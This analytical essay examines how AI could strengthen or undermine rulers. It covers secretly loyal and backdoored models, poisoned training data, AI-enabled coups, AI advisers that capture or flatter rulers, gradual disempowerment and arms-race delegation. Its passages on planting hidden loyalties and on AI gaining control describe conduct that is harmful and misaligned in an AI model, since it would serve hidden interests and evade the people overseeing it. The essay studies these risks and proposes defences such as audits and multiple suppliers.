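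A language model that advises a ruler can also persuade him, by answering his doubts and choosing the arguments most likely to work on him. VRYAN only gave the Politburo a number each month, which members could ignore if they distrusted it.

No one can yet reliably verify a model's loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish basic backdoors from sophisticated secret loyalties. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular phrase, and attackers can already create one. Researchers at Anthropic needed only 250 malicious documents to plant one in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A secretly loyal model would serve someone's hidden interests in all kinds of situations, without needing such a phrase. Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models were not capable enough for this but that later ones might be soon.

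Testing a model's behaviour may not reveal even a simple backdoor. If the trigger is a specific eight-letter string, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of including it. Inspectors could also examine the training data and the model's internal workings, but Banerjee and Aarne consider the methods for this "significantly underdeveloped".

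### Why rulers might embrace it

Even a dictator needs people to fire on crowds, collect taxes and run factories, and these people can refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI would remove this constraint. As a hypothetical example, suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten commanders, each of whom is 90 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 35 percent. Replacing eight of them with machines that always obey raises that chance to 81 percent.

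Forethought describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. One is that leaders could make an AI workforce openly loyal to themselves. For example, a head of state might insist during a crisis that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers might never decide what the robots should do if his orders are illegal.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone, most likely the head of the company that makes it. Once he had replaced his engineers with obedient AI, he could order it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, without any other person having to know. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, until an army bought a model that had it.

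A few leaders could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack the army's machines or build weapons in secret. They would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

AI could also help a regime to last. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Unlike human supporters, who change their minds and die, the saved model would stay the same. However, it would fall behind the models of rival states, so the scheme would work best for a regime that had no rivals left. A regime with a serious rival would have to upgrade and then establish the new model's loyalty again.

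In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes two ways AI could free an autocrat from having to choose loyal but mediocre subordinates. He could monitor able subordinates more closely or replace them with AI. The regimes in these cases did a good deal of monitoring, mostly of people who could not resist, but very rarely replaced people with machines. Even for Perimeter, the Soviet military apparently preferred a human crew. But no ruler in these cases had a machine that could command an army or run a ministry, so their caution may not be a good guide to what rulers with more capable AI would do.

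### How an AI could capture a ruler

Gunitsky recalls a fable by Stanisław Lem about a paranoid robot king who kills his ministers and family. The king then has himself extended mechanically into every corner of his capital, so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, gives real dictators a similar warning. He says that subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. An AI more capable than its master would be the most dangerous subordinate. It could also take control more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because whoever controls the dictator controls the state.

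As an invented example, suppose an AI adviser has a 30 percent chance of persuading any given decision-maker to adopt a disastrous policy. A dictator who decides alone will adopt it 30 percent of the time. If a cabinet, a parliament and a court must all agree, and each judges independently, the chance falls below 3 percent. It rises back towards 30 percent if all three consult the same model and make the same mistake. A democracy that buys its advice from one supplier therefore loses much of this protection.

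Harari's argument requires the AI to have an aim, either its own or one that somebody gave it. Rulers are also practised at playing subordinates off against each other, and could put the same question to two models from different suppliers. Comparing the answers would expose a flaw in only one of the models, but not a flaw that both had picked up from the same training data.

No computer gained control over a ruler in any of the cases. VRYAN came closest, but its scores do not seem to have controlled Soviet leaders' judgement, and it could not argue or act. The eunuchs of the Tang court are a better precedent than VRYAN for an AI that decides what a ruler reads.

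### Simulated loyalty

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that machines cannot be loyal, because an AI agent can imitate devotion to the nation or the Party but cannot feel it.

A ruler may need obedience more than devotion, and he can often get it from officials who only pretend to be loyal, because they have salaries, families and a fear of prison. A machine's obedience depends on its training, which may not cover the situation in which the ruler most needs it. During a coup, for example, two people may both claim to be the lawful leader, or someone may imitate the ruler's voice and order the guards to stand down. Forethought also expects developers to struggle to specify what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

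Veitch's objection therefore matters a great deal when a regime delegates the work of palace guards to computers, but very little when it delegates the processing of tax returns. He also warns that AI will leave authoritarian governments with more redundant and disaffected citizens to manage.

### Rulers who hear their own mistakes

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous. They write that it can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

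For example, two towns might have the same proportion of dissidents, one person in a hundred, but the police suspect the first town more. They check 2,000 people in the first town and find 20 dissidents, and check 1,000 in the second and find 10. If a program then distributes the next 3,000 checks in proportion to the number of dissidents found in each town, it will again send 2,000 to the first. The results will seem to confirm the original suspicion every time, although it was wrong.

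Flattery from language models would make this worse. A Princeton study discussed in Marcus's *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* found that such flattery can convince people of things that are far from true. A ruler who already punishes bad news would be unlikely to notice these errors.

The cases support this argument better than they support Harari's. Operation RYAN produced alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, and in Xinjiang the authorities treated faulty records as a reason to investigate harder. But a badly informed regime can survive for a long time, so AI could make a dictator more dangerous without bringing him down any sooner.

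Democracies can make such mistakes too. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN story that an AI-assisted American intelligence report wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Military planes were apparently already in the air when human intelligence caught the error. A ruler whose analysts were afraid to contradict the AI would be less likely to get such a correction in time.

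### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their influence over a state without anyone plotting to seize power or any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people largely because they need them. Taxpayers fund the government, officials run it, and soldiers defend it and can refuse its orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to give this work to AI because of competition with other states, cheaper administration, and the appeal of officials who do not take bribes or build up power of their own. The state would then have less reason to educate its people or listen to them.

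They compare such a state to an oil exporter that can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. In the milder outcome, people enjoy good services and low crime but can no longer change what the government does, even if they still vote. In the worse outcome, people lose basic freedoms and may be unable to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Strikes and mutinies work because the state needs the people who take part, so they would stop working if the state no longer needed those people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats such an explanation as essential to any prediction of this kind.

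The UAE is a partial test of how rulers treat citizens whose labour they need less, because its government can rely on oil and foreign workers. It still gives many citizens secure jobs. Rulers may therefore keep paying for loyalty when they no longer need their citizens' labour, at least while discontented citizens could threaten them. An automated police force would reduce that threat, and with it the reason to keep paying.

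*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That may be unrealistic if the same process damages a country's institutions, since failing institutions could struggle to supply the electricity, chips and engineers that progress requires. The criticism matters less for the milder outcome, in which the economy keeps growing.

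A ruler could also lose influence. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), AI increases the state's capacity but makes its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Officials may keep signing decisions while AI infrastructure determines which policies are possible. An autocrat in this position would have lost control, even if he remained in office and every system appeared to be working.

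### If the ruler delegates and gains power

A ruler would probably start by replacing clerks and informers, who can do little to resist, and then move on to the police and parts of the army. He might not need new laws. As Forethought notes, governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, so cheap AI labour would let him enforce neglected laws against his opponents.

A good sign that AI had given a ruler more power would be that he began to mistreat supporters he used to need, for instance by cutting his guards' pay, and got away with it. Another would be rules requiring government AI to obey him personally instead of his office or the law. Outsiders could also check whether his reversals of the AI's decisions take effect everywhere, because if they don't, someone or something else is in charge. Staff cuts are weaker evidence, since they would show only that AI had replaced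 people. So is a purge of generals, since Xi Jinping has removed many of them without putting machines in their place.

Rivalry with another state makes this outcome more likely, because it gives the ruler a reason to put AI into the army quickly and under his own command. People who warned of a coup would struggle to be heard, since their fears would sound speculative next to the danger of losing a war. The exception is a ruler who has to import his AI. Rivalry would push him to adopt it sooner, but his supplier would hold some of the power he gained.

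### If the ruler delegates and loses control

An AI that advises a ruler might come to pursue aims that nobody intended, or it might serve an engineer, a supplier or a foreign government. The ruler could find it hard to tell which, because the early stages would look much the same. In both cases, the AI performs well, the ruler accepts more of its advice, and the people who could do the work without it retire or leave. Harari has said that the only thing still missing for an algorithm to take over an authoritarian regime is enough trust in it among the regime's leaders.

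Niu identifies several warning signs that an organization could record: officials find it harder to trace the evidence behind a recommendation, the decision-maker sees fewer options, and people who disagree have fewer ways to object. Niu also recounts how Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, but he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and after that everyone was afraid of him. The equivalent sign in a modern ministry would be officials losing their posts for contradicting the AI, even when they are right.

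A ministry could test whether its human review means anything by planting 20 errors among the day's recommendations. If reviewers caught only two of them rather than 18, they would be signing decisions rather than making them. This test would be more informative than the ruler's approval rate, because he should approve nearly everything the AI recommends if the system is excellent. The ministry could also switch off the AI for a day to see whether the staff can manage without it. Outsiders would seldom learn the results, and a lack of scandals should not reassure them, since Niu's data suggest that capable states may hide their AI failures.

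Rivalry can push rulers into this danger even when they understand it. Suppose that two hostile states each face a 10 percent chance of defeat if neither hands its army to AI. If only one does, its risk falls to 5 percent and the other's rises to 20 percent. If both do, the advantages cancel out and each is back at 10 percent. Delegation also carries a 4 percent chance of losing control of the army, which each ruler considers as bad as defeat. Adding the two dangers gives each ruler the following total risk:

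| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler holds back | 10% | 20% |
| Ruler delegates | 9% | 14% |

Each ruler is better off delegating whatever the other does, so both delegate and face a 14 percent risk instead of the 10 percent they would face if neither did. If the chance of losing control were 7 percent, each ruler's choice would depend on whether he trusted his rival to hold back. If he did, he would hold back too, because delegating would raise his risk from 10 to 12 percent. If he expected his rival to delegate, he would do the same, because that would lower his risk from 20 to 17 percent. Promises of human control, such as China's, could then make a difference, but only if each side could verify that the other was keeping them.

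A rival could also cause the loss of control directly. Banerjee and Aarne warn that foreign intelligence services could plant malicious material in the public code that developers use for training. A state that rushed training would have less time to find the material.

### If officials block delegation and the state falls behind

Officials who expect AI to expose or replace them have good reason to obstruct it early. AI could eventually do their work, and it could also obtain information without them, as Zero Trust did with satellite images. During the transition, a ruler still needs his officials to supply data and keep the government running, but they will have little bargaining power once he has working substitutes for them.

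Ministries that resist AI in a centralized regime would rarely refuse it openly. More likely, they would report high adoption but employ as many people as before and take just as long to reach decisions. They may buy systems that cannot exchange data, cite secrecy laws when an inspector asks for access, or confine AI trials to remote districts. They would use AI to draft letters and summarize meetings, while the same officials still decided contracts and appointments.

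A government might also hold back because it fears accidents, which could look similar from outside. We can tell the two motives apart by what the government restricts. If it fears accidents, we would expect it to spend money on testing and limit dangerous systems regardless of whom they affect. If officials are protecting themselves, the discretion hypothesis predicts that they will resist systems that monitor them but readily buy ones that monitor the public.

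Foreign competition gives the ruler a reason to overrule obstructive officials, but it did not save OGAS. It helped computing most in the Soviet armed forces, whose computers did not threaten the civilian ministries. A state under similar pressures could therefore have advanced military AI while its civilian administration lags behind. It might also try to catch up by buying or stealing a rival's models, but it would be even less able to check their loyalty than that of its own models.

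A government that delays delegating decisions to opaque systems keeps officials who can limit the ruler by refusing orders, and it has time to learn from other countries' failures. But if a less cautious autocracy pulls far enough ahead, it may be able to dominate the states that waited.

### Democracies and private laboratories

Elected leaders also want officials who do as they are told, and companies want workers who never refuse. Forethought applies its argument to both democracies and autocracies, and thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely people to install secret loyalties. *From Democracies to Autocracies* adds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, which matters to any government with a limited budget. Veitch thinks democracies are no better able than dictatorships to control AI, because they have already failed to restrain large technology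 companies. Robodebt is evidence against the strongest version of his claim, because courts did stop it, though slowly.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a writer using the name nonplus, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, so it leaves out loss of control. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8 percent. These figures rest mainly on the author's intuition, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the exact numbers.

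The ranking depends partly on whether governments can see what happens inside AI companies. nonplus gives company leaders a low figure, reasoning that a government would notice a company becoming too powerful and could stop it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, because governments had little oversight of the systems companies used internally, which would allow a small group to act quickly and in secret. If that remains true, the company routes should have a higher figure.

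Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and let independent auditors check it for secret loyalties. A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but legislators, courts and rival companies would have reasons to object.

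Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies. A dictator has an obvious reason to reject them, but his closest colleagues do not. A minister or general who could be removed next benefits from computer systems that act only when several leaders agree, and he has to secure that arrangement while the ruler still needs him.
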